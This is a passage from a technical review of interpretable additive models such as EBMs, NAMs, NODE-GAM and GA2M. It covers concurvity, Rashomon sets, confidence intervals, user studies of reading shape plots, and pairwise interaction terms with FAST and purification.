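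Chang and colleagues' NODE-GAM uses trees trained by gradient descent. It adapts a design from *Neural Oblivious Decision Ensembles for Deep Learning on Tabular Data* (2019), in which a split can send a case partly to each side. At the start of training, each tree uses a weighted mixture of inputs. Over the first 4,000 steps, training gradually shifts all the weight to a single input, so only the finished model is additive. The trees form several layers, and a gate passes one tree's output to a later tree only if both use the same input.

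On eight medium-sized data sets, NODE-GAMs, EBMs and splines were about equally accurate. On six data sets with roughly 500,000 cases or more, the spline program ran out of memory five times, and the EBM could not handle the one with 2,000 inputs. On the five data sets the EBM could handle, NODE-GAM's error was on average only 0.5% lower. Gradient training also helps when few outcomes are known, because the model can first learn to fill in hidden input values, which requires no outcomes, and then train on the cases with known outcomes. With at most 10% of the outcomes, NODE-GAMs trained this way beat EBMs on three of six data sets.

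Bouchiat and colleagues wanted a better measure of uncertainty than the spread of an ensemble. Their LA-NAM finds the best weights and then measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from them. Where the fit worsens quickly, the data determine the curve well and its error band is narrow. The calculation treats the subnetworks as independent. Without this assumption, the bands would be too wide, because the data don't determine the height of each curve separately. This assumption also makes the curves' uncertainties add up to the score's uncertainty, so a doctor can see which input makes a prediction doubtful.

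LA-NAM also learns how strongly to pull each curve towards zero. On MIMIC-III it flattened the bicarbonate curve, because another blood value, the anion gap, is partly calculated from bicarbonate and carries the same information. After Bouchiat and colleagues removed the anion gap and retrained the model, low bicarbonate raised the predicted risk of death. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant, and uncertainty bands that treat the curves as independent don't show this. LA-NAM's AUC was 0.796, compared with 0.787 for an EBM, 0.776 for a NAM with ExU units and 0.790 for a NAM with ReLU units, so the size of its lead over NAMs depends mostly on which units the NAM uses.

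*Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2024) simplifies the network instead. Its model, GP-NAM, builds each curve from 100 cosine waves with fixed frequencies and shifts, and learns only the weight of each wave. Fitting is then an ordinary linear or logistic regression. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, and repeated runs give the same curves. For loan data with five inputs, GP-NAM has 501 parameters, compared with about 32,000 for a NAM. One pass through the data took 0.05 seconds on a CPU, while the NAM took 5.5 seconds on a GPU.

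This method is close to the spline method but uses fixed waves instead of fixed bumps, and it loses little or no accuracy. Zhang, Barr and Paisley compared five additive models on eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. EBMs, NODE-GAMs, neural basis models and GP-NAMs each had the highest AUC on two data sets, while plain NAMs had the highest on none. The EBM's AUC was less than 0.01 below the best on the other six.

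Even these rankings are uncertain, because the scores don't all seem to come from the same test cases. NODE-GAM's 0.832 on MIMIC-II matches the figure that Chang and colleagues published, but the EBM's score here is 0.851, compared with 0.835 in their tests. None of this suggests that a curve with one input needs a deep network, but researchers continue to extend the design. *EviNAM* (2026) proposes another way to estimate uncertainty, and *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) deals with choosing inputs and adding interaction terms.

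### Depth before and after mixing

A subnetwork with fifty layers would be as easy to plot as one with a single layer. Each unit in the first layer of the age subnetwork computes a number from age alone. Every later unit combines such numbers, so its output also depends only on age. The subnetwork therefore gives one contribution for each age, however many layers it has. The shape functions are still exact, context-independent and editable, with one plot per input. As with an EBM's trees, a modeller can replace the finished subnetwork with a lookup table. The same holds for neural basis models, which process age and heart rate with the same network but in separate calculations, and for NODE-GAM, whose gates keep the inputs separate.

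The difficulty begins when a unit adds two inputs together and then bends the result. Compare two models, where max(0, z) is the ReLU cut-off:

- Separate: score = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂)
- Mixed: score = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

In the separate model, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the score. In the mixed model, the same change adds nothing if x₂ is 0 and adds 1 if x₂ is 1, so no single curve can describe the effect of x₁, even though the model has only one unit. The effect depends on x₂ because the unit applies a nonlinearity after adding the inputs. Addition alone would not cause this, since every additive score is a sum.

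Every GAM for a yes-or-no outcome already contains one such bend, where it converts the score to a probability. Readers can allow for that step because its curve is fixed in advance and always rises. A learned curve applied after a sum can bend anywhere, so readers have to study it too.

In a larger system, the guarantees cover only the additive part. The curves in the Covid-19 model exactly describe the estimated benefit of a treatment, but not the predicted risk of death, which is calculated from that benefit afterwards. Inputs can also be mixed before they reach the additive part. Radenovic and colleagues used a neural basis model to identify 200 bird species in photographs. An image network turned each photograph into 278 scores for visible traits, such as orange legs or striped wings, and the basis model then added up one curve per trait. It identified 76.8% of the birds correctly, the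 same as an unrestricted network using the same scores. Its plots show exactly how the "orange legs" score affects the prediction. But the image network computes that score from many pixels at once, so the plots cannot show whether the score depends on the bird's legs.

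## When does a shape-function plot mislead its reader?

The plots of a GAM with no interaction terms and no stacked layers can still mislead. They show exactly how one model computes its score, but they don't show that another model with different curves may predict just as well. People also misread correct plots.

### Two ways to redraw the curves

Training compares only the total score with the outcome, so it cannot distinguish between sets of curves that have the same total. Centring prevents only the simplest case, in which a constant Δ is subtracted from one curve and added to another. It requires each curve to average zero over the training data. If f₁ averages zero, then f₁ + Δ averages Δ, so Δ must be zero.

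Centring does not remove concurvity, which occurs when a function of one input nearly equals a sum of functions of the others:

h₁(x₁) ≈ h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

For any number Δ, one can then add Δ·h₁ to the first curve and subtract Δ·h₂, Δ·h₃ and so on from the others. The score changes by

Δ·[h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂) − … − hₚ(xₚ)]

which is close to zero for the cases in the data. All the h functions can average zero, so the new curves are as well centred as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues note that flexible curves such as those of a NAM make the problem worse, because they can take on more of the shapes that cancel. Pair terms and stacked layers add further freedoms of this kind.

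Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, give an example with two inputs. The first, x₁, is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, x₂ is its absolute value, and the outcome equals x₂. The two inputs have zero correlation, so a routine check for correlated inputs would find nothing. Yet each of these models predicts perfectly:

- f₁ = 0 and f₂ = x₂
- f₁ = |x₁| and f₂ = 0
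- f₁ = −|x₁| and f₂ = 2x₂

The plot for x₁ is flat in the first model, a V in the second and an upside-down V in the third. All three models are exact and context-independent. Their predictions differ only where x₂ ≠ |x₁|, which never happens in these data.

In real data, the relation between inputs is looser and does not always hold. For example, the number of bedrooms in a Californian district usually rises with the number of households. Two models that divide the effect differently between these inputs could give similar predictions for most districts but very different ones for a holiday town with many empty houses.

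### Equal errors from different inputs

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters, using artificial data from an earlier study of concurvity. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The other inputs and the outcome Y follow from them:

- X₄ = X₂³ + X₃² + noise
- X₅ = X₃² + noise
- X₆ = X₂² + X₄² + noise
- X₇ = X₁X₂ + noise
- Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the inputs and 0.5 in Y. Only X₁, X₅ and X₆ appear in the equation for Y. But X₅ is almost the square of X₃, so a model can replace the curve X₅³ with the curve X₃⁶. Zhang and colleagues trained NAMs on different sets of inputs, five times each:

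| Inputs | Root mean squared error on test data |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.5205 ± 0.0096 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.5281 ± 0.0123 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.5387 ± 0.0092 |

No model can get an average error below 0.5, because of the noise in Y. Replacing X₅³ with X₃⁶ raises this limit only to about 0.5025. The measured difference in error between the two smaller models is 0.011, about the same as the variation between training runs, so it gives little reason to prefer either.

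Someone who saw only the second model's plots would conclude that X₅ matters and might ignore X₃, while someone who saw only the third model's plots would do the opposite. Which plot is more useful depends on the purpose. In these equations X₃ affects Y by changing X₅, so a person who can control X₃ but not X₅ needs to know about X₃. Zhang and colleagues think one stable model is enough for automating a decision, where people mainly want predictable behaviour. They consider it unsafe to rely on a single set of inputs for learning about the data.

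### Penalising curves that move together

Siems and colleagues try to make training settle on curves that don't overlap. They add a penalty to the prediction error:

error + λ · R, where R is the average of |correlation of fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ)| over all pairs of inputs

R lies between 0 and 1, and λ sets its weight. If every correlation is zero, the model's contributions cannot cancel one another, because a contribution that varies cannot equal a sum of contributions it is uncorrelated with. The method needs gradient-based training, so it works for NAMs but not for ordinary EBMs.

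The benefit is easiest to see in NeuralProphet, a forecasting model that adds a daily curve and a weekly curve, each a sum of waves. The seventh wave of the weekly curve repeats once a day, so it is identical to the first wave of the daily curve. When Siems and colleagues allowed 400 waves per curve, both plots showed rapid oscillations that cancelled when the curves were added. The penalty removed most of the overlap and reduced accuracy only slightly.

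On the California house-price data, the penalty cut R from about 0.2 to 0.05. The curves for population and number of households had shown large effects that mostly cancelled each other, and the penalty made both effects small. The curve for median income, which is largely unrelated to the other inputs, hardly changed. The test error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues consider this increase modest, but it is about a third of the 0.17 advantage that a NAM had over linear regression on this data set in the original NAM tests.

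The penalty also doesn't determine which input gets the effect. When Siems and colleagues made two inputs identical, training with the penalty assigned the effect to one of them at random. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the effect went more often to the one that actually drove the outcome. For latitude and longitude in California, the importance of each input fell into two clusters across 60 training runs. A reader who sees only one of these models can't tell from its clean plot that another run could have produced a different one.

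Zhang and colleagues then built a counterexample to the idea that uncorrelated curves are understandable ones:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

The two inputs follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. A small increase in the smaller input raises the outcome at a rate of 0.9, while a small increase in the larger one lowers it at a rate of 0.1. An additive model cannot represent this. Its best fit is two nearly straight lines, each with a slope of 0.4, the average of 0.9 and −0.1. That slope is wrong for every individual case.

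As Zhang and colleagues increased λ, the curves became less correlated but remained non-linearly dependent. Correlation measures only linear association. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, a straight line in x₁ and a V-shaped curve in x₂ can have zero correlation, although the first contribution largely determines the second. Siems and colleagues had seen something similar with their absolute-value data, where their penalty reduced the correlation between the two contributions from 0.92 to −0.03, but one then looked like the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising a measure that also captures non-linear dependence.

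That would not fully solve their example, because the function contains an interaction, which no additive model can represent. Real data often contain interactions too, and the penalised plots would not reveal them.

### Different algorithms, different stories

The choice of fitting method also changes the curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares nine kinds of GAM on ten data sets with binary outcomes. On ProPublica's data about defendants in Florida, three of them had similar AUCs, between 0.742 and 0.745, but different curves. The spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the EBM showed none. In the spline model, risk also rose steeply with length of stay, but the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), which favours flat curves with few jumps, showed no effect.

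The EBM variant differs from the standard EBM only in that it always adds the next tree to whichever input reduces the error most, rather than cycling through the inputs. Strong inputs therefore absorb effects that they share with weaker ones, so a flat curve for race in such a model isn't evidence that the predictions are unrelated to race. Overall accuracy can't show whether they are related either, since removing race from the standard EBM raised its total loss by only 0.1%.

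The people most affected belong to small groups. On the Florida data, the variant's loss was 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants. On census income data, it was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people in the "other" race category. The exact percentages mean little because these groups are so small, and the variant did slightly better than the standard EBM for the 11 Native American defendants.

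Real data don't come with the correct curves, so Chang and colleagues also made artificial outcomes. They fitted five kinds of GAM to real inputs and outcomes, treated each fitted model as the truth, and generated new outcomes from it. Then they trained every method on the new outcomes and measured how far its curves were from the true ones. Each method's score is its worst result across the five kinds of GAM used as the truth, on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best.

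| Method | Average AUC, ten data sets | Worst-case match to the true curves, six data sets |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost restricted to one input per tree | 0.866 | 52 |
| EBM | 0.866 | 38 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 54 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20 |

The first four methods are almost equally accurate but differ considerably in how well they recover the true curves. Each tends to do best when the same method generated those curves, so a modeller who doesn't know whether the true curves are smooth or jumpy cannot know which plot to believe.

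Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods, partly because trees can reveal oddities in data. In the MIMIC-II intensive care data, the EBM curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest the dips occur because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers. But in their artificial data, when the true curve was a smooth spline, the tree methods' curves still jumped at 225 and dropped at 175. The real dips may well reflect treatment, but an EBM plot alone doesn't establish that.

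### Exploring all the good models

If many models are about equally good, one response is to examine all of them. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a way to approximate this set for GAMs whose curves have a limited number of steps.

They first fix where the steps are, so that a model is just a list of step heights, ω. The loss is then a bowl-shaped function of ω with a single lowest point. The good models are those whose loss is below a chosen threshold, such as 1% above the minimum, and they form one connected region around that point. Zhong and colleagues fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside this region:

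(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

Here ω_c is the centre, and the matrix Q determines how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the heights can change without raising the loss much, as they can when concurvity lets one curve take over part of another's effect. To study models with fewer steps, one can force neighbouring heights to be equal, which slices the ellipsoid. Computing a slice takes less than a millisecond, compared with 300 to 1,100 seconds to fit a new ellipsoid.

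With the ellipsoid, a user can find the range of an input's importance across good models. In a data set about diabetes, blood glucose was the most important input in every good model. A user can also request a particular shape. The blood pressure curve in the same data had a jump at about 60, and in 0.04 seconds the program found a good model in which the curve never rises. When Zhong and colleagues asked for a completely level curve at the jump, no good model had one, and the closest had a small step. Requesting a shape this way is safer than freely editing an EBM, which can reduce accuracy without the editor noticing.

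The program can also check whether a jump is stable. Zhong and colleagues looked at the dip near 330 in the MIMIC-II curve for oxygen transfer from lungs to blood. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had the dip, but some of the others had an upward jump at the same place. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only about 0.01% of patients fall there. That is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of the dip, that the many patients without a measurement all have the value 332. Perhaps the two groups prepared the data differently, or the unstable step lies next to 332 rather than on it.

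The figure of 7,012 is a share of the ellipsoid's volume, which depends on the threshold and on where the steps are, so it is also not a 70% probability that the dip is real. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that there are also so many possible sets of steps that a person may not be able to make sense of them. Zhang and colleagues still think the best available compromise is to give experts several good models.

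The statistician Leo Breiman, who named the Rashomon effect in 2001, used it to argue against interpreting any fitted model as a description of nature. Rudin, a co-author of the ellipsoid work, replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that having many good models is mostly an advantage. If the good models fill a large region of the space of complicated functions, some simpler function probably lies close to one of them, so a readable model can be as accurate as a black box. Rudin expects this mainly where outcomes are noisy, as in medicine or criminal justice, and not in tasks like recognising objects in images.

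That argument supports using GAMs for prediction, but Rudin concedes Breiman's point about description. To learn how the data were generated, Rudin recommends methods of causal inference and variable importance that don't depend on a single model.

### Confidence intervals for EBM curves

The error bars on an ordinary EBM plot come from retraining the model on resampled data. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, tested how often such error bars contain the true value and developed an alternative based on statistical theory.

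Their main change is to average the trees instead of adding them up. A standard EBM adds a small multiple of each new tree t to the curve. The modified version computes the curve after round b as

f_b = ((b − 1)/b) · f_(b−1) + (λ/b) · t_b

where λ is the learning rate. As the number of rounds grows, the curve settles on a fixed formula in which its height at any input value is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes. If r is the list of weights and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the standard error of the height is σ times the length of r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Some versions also shrink the curve, so the program has to scale the estimate and its interval back up.

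Fang and colleagues generated 1,000 cases from additive models with known curves and measured how often 95% intervals for the model's prediction contained the true value:

| Number of inputs | Coverage, resampled EBM | Coverage, new method | Average width, resampled EBM | Average width, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 95.1% | 0.39 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 37% | 95.1% | 0.55 | 3.07 |
| 15 | 45% | 94.5% | 0.68 | 3.52 |
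| 20 | 51% | 94.8% | 0.80 | 3.90 |

The resampled intervals missed the true value about half the time or more, which is a reason to distrust narrow error bars on published plots. These include the error bars around the jump at age 67 in the pneumonia model, although that model predicts a yes-or-no outcome and these tests used numerical ones.

The new intervals achieve their stated coverage but are five to seven times as wide. In these tests, the modified model's prediction error was also 29% higher with five inputs and 72% higher with twenty. The table reports coverage only for whole predictions. For individual curves, Fang and colleagues plot a separate example with four inputs and judge the coverage there to be good.

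The theory assumes that the true model is additive, that its curves have limited steepness, and that the noise is independent and equally large everywhere. It also assumes that each tree's split positions are independent of its leaf values, and that the way the program picks splits stops changing after some point in training. The method seems to tolerate some violations. One of the test curves contains a jump, which is infinitely steep, but coverage was still close to 95%.

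Concurvity is a more serious limitation. The fastest version of the method assumes there is none, meaning that centred functions of different inputs never overlap. The version in the table, which fits each input's trees to what the other inputs leave unexplained, allows some overlap, but less as the number of inputs grows. Fang and colleagues checked this condition on data and found it plausible. Even so, the theory gives the least support when inputs are strongly dependent, which is when a reader most needs to know how far a curve could move. The intervals also describe only how much one kind of model would vary with new data, and leave out the differences between splines, trees and other methods.

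### What data scientists notice

All these remedies assume that someone looks at the plots critically. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) with people who build models for a living. Three of the six researchers had helped write InterpretML, the library that contains the EBM.

The researchers first gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company an income data set, a trained model and a tool for inspecting it. Six used the GAM plots from InterpretML and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the age of 10% of the people with high incomes with the average, 38, which produced a spike in the age plot. They then asked questions that should have led participants to each fault, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

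| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to guide improvements | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| Education recorded twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Same employer listed under several names | 1 |

The duplicated education input is a case of concurvity, since the model can split one effect between two plots, making each look unimportant. Only three people raised a concern about the duplication. The average participant found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One user of the GAM plots said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

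The second part was an online survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Each saw plots from one of the two tools. For about half of them, Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared most important. People with GAM plots answered more factual questions correctly than people with SHAP plots, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. This favours GAMs, although the comparison is imperfect because the tools explained different models, albeit with nearly equal accuracy.

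People can read values from a GAM plot fairly well and still fail to question them. Rearranging the names lowered participants' confidence in the model, but few said that anything was suspicious, and it did not measurably change whether they considered the model ready for use. Only 18% of all participants gave it a low rating for readiness, and 14% were neutral. Many of the rest relied on intuition or on the mere existence of the charts.

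### How many curves people can take in

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) studied how much effort it takes to read the plots. They divide a curve into "visual chunks" at each peak and trough, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. In a first experiment, 305 people were timed as they memorised plots for 4, 8 or 12 inputs. On a logarithmic scale of reading time, an additional wiggly curve added about twice as much as an additional straight line, and showing a straight-line effect as a bar instead of a graph reduced the amount it added by about a third.

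The formula for reading time accounted for only 34% of the variation between people. It also gives weak evidence about wiggles themselves, because most of the curved graphs had similar numbers of chunks. Taken literally, the formula predicts that adding chunks to a fixed number of curves slightly reduces reading time. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, address the question of wiggles more directly by relating properties such as the number of peaks and troughs to the mental effort people report.

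Abdul and colleagues used their measure to build simplified GAMs, which keep a few curves, turn the others into straight lines and drop weak inputs. In the main experiment, 398 people saw a full GAM, a simplified one or a short linear model of Boston house prices. Participants redrew the curves from memory and worked out how a change in one input would affect the price. Abdul and colleagues conclude that simplification can lower mental effort without reducing accuracy, or raise accuracy without more effort. This depends on the data, since some data sets have several strongly curved effects that a simple model would lose.

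These results apply to people who are good at reading charts. Participants had to score at least 80% on a test of reading line and bar charts, and only about one in five of those who started the main survey qualified. The general public would probably find a page of twelve shape functions much harder to read.

These experiments all used plots of additive models or SHAP values, so they provide no direct evidence about diagrams of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, where a reader also has to follow the output of one curve into the next.

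## What do interaction terms add, and what do they cost the reader?

A GAM has no term for an effect that depends on a second input, such as the joint effect of latitude and longitude on Californian house prices. The usual remedy is to add terms for selected pairs of inputs. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, named the resulting model GA2M:

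g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum contains the shape functions, and the second has one term for each selected pair of inputs. A pair term assigns a contribution to every combination of its two inputs' values. Its plot is a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the size of the contribution. An EBM stores each pair term as a grid of cells.

The number of possible interaction terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the 5,000 inputs in one of Lou and colleagues' data sets form about 12.5 million pairs. *LIT-LVM* (2025) notes that a model with every pair often has more terms than the data have cases, and can overfit even with the standard penalties. Someone building a GA2M therefore has to decide which pairs to include.

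### Ranking pairs with FAST

Fitting a full heat map for every pair would take too long, so Lou and colleagues developed a quick test called FAST:

1. Fit a GAM without pair terms and compute its residuals.
2. Take one pair of inputs and cut the range of each input once. The two cuts divide the plane into four quadrants.
3. Predict the average residual in each quadrant, and record the squared error that remains.
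4. Try every combination of cuts. The lowest error is the pair's score.
5. Score all the other pairs in the same way and rank them.

Suppose the outcome is x₁x₂, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common. The best additive model predicts −0.25 when both inputs are 0, 0.25 when one of them is 1, and 0.75 when both are. Its residuals are +0.25 when the inputs are equal and −0.25 when they differ. They average zero for each value of x₁ and for each value of x₂, so no change to a single curve can improve the fit. Adding the average residual in each of the four quadrants to the prediction removes the error completely. For a pair that doesn't interact, the average residual is close to zero in every quadrant, so the same correction hardly reduces the error.

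FAST saves time by dividing each input into a few intervals (eight in most of the tests) and storing running totals of the residuals. It then needs only one pass through the data for each pair of inputs, however many combinations of cuts it tries.

The program keeps the highest-ranked pairs, freezes the one-input curves and learns the heat maps by boosting on the residuals. Ordinary decision trees are poorly suited to this step because they choose their first split by how much it reduces the error on its own, and in the example no single split reduces it. Lou and colleagues therefore search for three splits together: one on the first input and, on each side of it, a separate split on the second input.

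On an artificial function with ten inputs and 11 interacting pairs, FAST ranked ten of the true pairs at the top. It took less than a second once the additive model was ready. The most accurate competing method found all 11 pairs but took almost a week. FAST needs plenty of data, though. With 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs, it ranked the pairs reasonably well only when it had about a million cases.

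Correlated inputs can produce false pairs. If x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₆ is nearly a copy of x₁, then x₆ also seems to interact with x₂. In Lou and colleagues' test, the false heat map faded during boosting because the true pair explained the residuals better. FAST can also miss true pairs. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) found this in its simulations. One possible reason is that four quadrants are too coarse for some patterns. On a four-by-four checkerboard, the best choice of cuts explains only 11% of the variation.

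Some other methods save time by considering a pair only if each input has its own effect. But if the outcome is 1 only when exactly one of two evenly distributed inputs is 1, neither input has any effect on average. These methods would skip the pair, whereas FAST would find it.

### The four properties with pair terms

Exactness survives. The curves, heat maps and constant still add up to the score for every input.

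Context independence becomes weaker. In the earlier example of an invented patient, a worsening respiration rate added 0.5 to the score. Suppose the model also has a pair term for respiration rate and age, and the same deterioration adds another 0.3 through this term for patients over 80 but subtracts 0.1 for younger ones. The total change is then 0.8 or 0.4, depending on age. Temperature still makes no difference, because it has no pair term with respiration rate. In general, changing x₁ from a to b changes the score by

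f₁(b) − f₁(a) + Σ [f₁ⱼ(b, xⱼ) − f₁ⱼ(a, xⱼ)]

where the sum runs over the inputs that share a heat map with x₁. A reader needs to know the values of these partner inputs and can ignore all the others. The partners' influences also simply add up, so a reader can look at one heat map at a time.

Interaction terms can greatly increase the number of plots. InterpretML defaults to five pair terms per input, so a model with 20 inputs can have up to 100 heat maps on top of its 20 curves. For the letter-recognition data, Lou and colleagues included all 120 pairs of the 16 inputs. They rank the terms by the standard deviation of their contributions so that a reader can start with the largest, but a reader who stops after ten plots does not have an exact description of the model.

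Editing also becomes harder. Someone who deletes the asthma curve from a pneumonia model must also check every heat map that involves asthma, since these may contain part of its effect. In the lateral-spreading model, each input appears in four heat maps, and changing any of them also changes the effect of the other input in that map.

### Moving main effects out of the heat maps

A heat map for x₁ and x₂ can contain effects that belong in the curve for x₁. Adding any function of x₁ to the heat map and subtracting it from the curve changes both plots but leaves the model the same function. Its predictions therefore stay the same for every possible input, whereas under concurvity different models' predictions match only on inputs like those in the data.

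Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, remove this ambiguity with a decomposition that statisticians have used for decades. The functional ANOVA splits any function F into a mean, main effects of single inputs, pair effects and higher-order parts, relative to a chosen distribution of the inputs. If the inputs are independent, the first three are:

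- f₀ = E[F]
- fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[F | xᵢ] − f₀
- fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[F | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

Here E[F | xᵢ] is the average of F over all the other inputs while xᵢ stays fixed. A pair effect therefore averages zero along every row and column of its heat map. These formulas don't hold when inputs are dependent, but the zero-average condition still does, with each cell weighted by how often its combination occurs. Only one decomposition meets this condition, except in degenerate cases such as one input being an exact copy of another.

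Lengerich and colleagues use a procedure called purification to separate interactions from the effects of single inputs in a tree-based model. It subtracts the average of each row of a heat map from that row and adds it to the curve of the input that defines the row. It does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column average is zero. It then moves the average of each curve into the model's constant. If the cells are weighted equally, one pass is enough. Otherwise, the amount left to move shrinks by at least half at every step.

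The function x₁x₂ illustrates the result. Before purification, one could write it as two flat curves plus a heat map that is 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the purified version for two populations in which the inputs are independent.

| | Each input is 1 with probability 0.5 | Each input is 1 with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Each curve at 0 | −0.25 | −0.81 |
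| Each curve at 1 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Step from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Heat map, both inputs 0 | +0.25 | +0.81 |
| Heat map, one input 1 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Heat map, both inputs 1 | +0.25 | +0.01 |

Both columns add up to x₁x₂ for every combination. If both inputs are 1, the second column gives 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1. The steps differ because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the product by x₂, which averages 0.5 in the first population and 0.9 in the second. The interaction accounts for a third of the variation in the first population and about 5% in the second.

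A main effect in a model with interactions is therefore always defined relative to an input distribution. If a hospital passes its model to another hospital with different patients, the predictions for any given patient stay the same, but the purified curves change. In an ordinary GAM, a new population would only shift the curves up or down.

Lengerich and colleagues say the weights should come from the true distribution, which is rarely known. They compare weights from the training data, equal weights for all cells, and a mixture of the two. In a model trained to imitate COMPAS, the choice of weights considerably changed the strength of the main effects.

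Purification matters most for models that don't fit the curves first. Lengerich and colleagues trained XGBoost on California house prices with at most two inputs per tree, and the heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The heat map had included the separate effects of latitude and longitude, which are high around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Purification removed the error.

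EBMs fit the curves before the pair terms, so purification has less to move from the pair terms into the curves. In an EBM for deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the age curve, but it markedly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appears in many pair terms. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, because they now included noise from the heat maps that a reader of the original curves could not see.

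Purification makes the description of one fitted model unique. It doesn't help choose between fitted models that make the same predictions on the data but differ elsewhere, so concurvity remains. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about methods that impose purification's zero-average conditions during training.

Whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale of the score. The product of two positive inputs is an interaction, but its logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂. A GAM with a logarithmic link function can therefore represent the product with two curves and no heat map.

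### What pair terms add in accuracy

On ten data sets, Lou and colleagues found that adding pair terms to a GAM lowered its error by an average of 16% for numerical outcomes and 19% for yes-or-no outcomes. Random forests had 17% and 21% less error than the GAM. Among the yes-or-no tasks, pair terms helped most on the letter data, where they reduced the share of wrong answers from 17.8% to 8.6%. The random forest got 6.2% wrong.

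The developers ran those tests themselves. In *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) compared five models from the GAM family with six standard ones on 12 data sets, mostly at default settings. Black-box models had the best result on eight data sets and the GAM family on five, including one tie. The researchers conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and describe the remaining gaps as very small. The largest gap for a numerical outcome was on bike rentals, where an EBM with ten pair terms had an error of 0.060 and XGBoost 0.041. The difference is small in absolute terms, but the EBM's error is almost 50% higher. Splines without pair terms had an error of 0.182.

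NAMs did worst on most of these data sets, which Zschech and colleagues attribute to overfitting at the default settings. The comparison also includes ExNN, a network that applies its curves to weighted mixtures of all the inputs. It was the most accurate of the five models on airline satisfaction, but the researchers found its plots hard to interpret when there were many inputs.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues repeated the comparison with extensive tuning. They compared seven GAMs with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets, training models 68,500 times in total, and again found no strict trade-off for tabular data. This means that readable models are not always less accurate, though they could still be substantially less accurate on some data sets.

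These comparisons don't isolate the contribution of the pair terms, because the models also differ in other ways. In *BAM*, Atsushi Koike trained EBMs with and without pair terms. The table shows the root mean squared error for three numerical outcomes.

| Model | California house prices | Bike rentals | White wine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM without pair terms | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 |
| EBM with pair terms | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 |
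| XGBoost | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.633 |

Pair terms halved the error for bike rentals, presumably because demand at eight in the morning depends heavily on whether it is a working day. They lowered the error by 16% for house prices and 4% for wine. On three yes-or-no tasks, they raised the AUC by 0.001 to 0.008.

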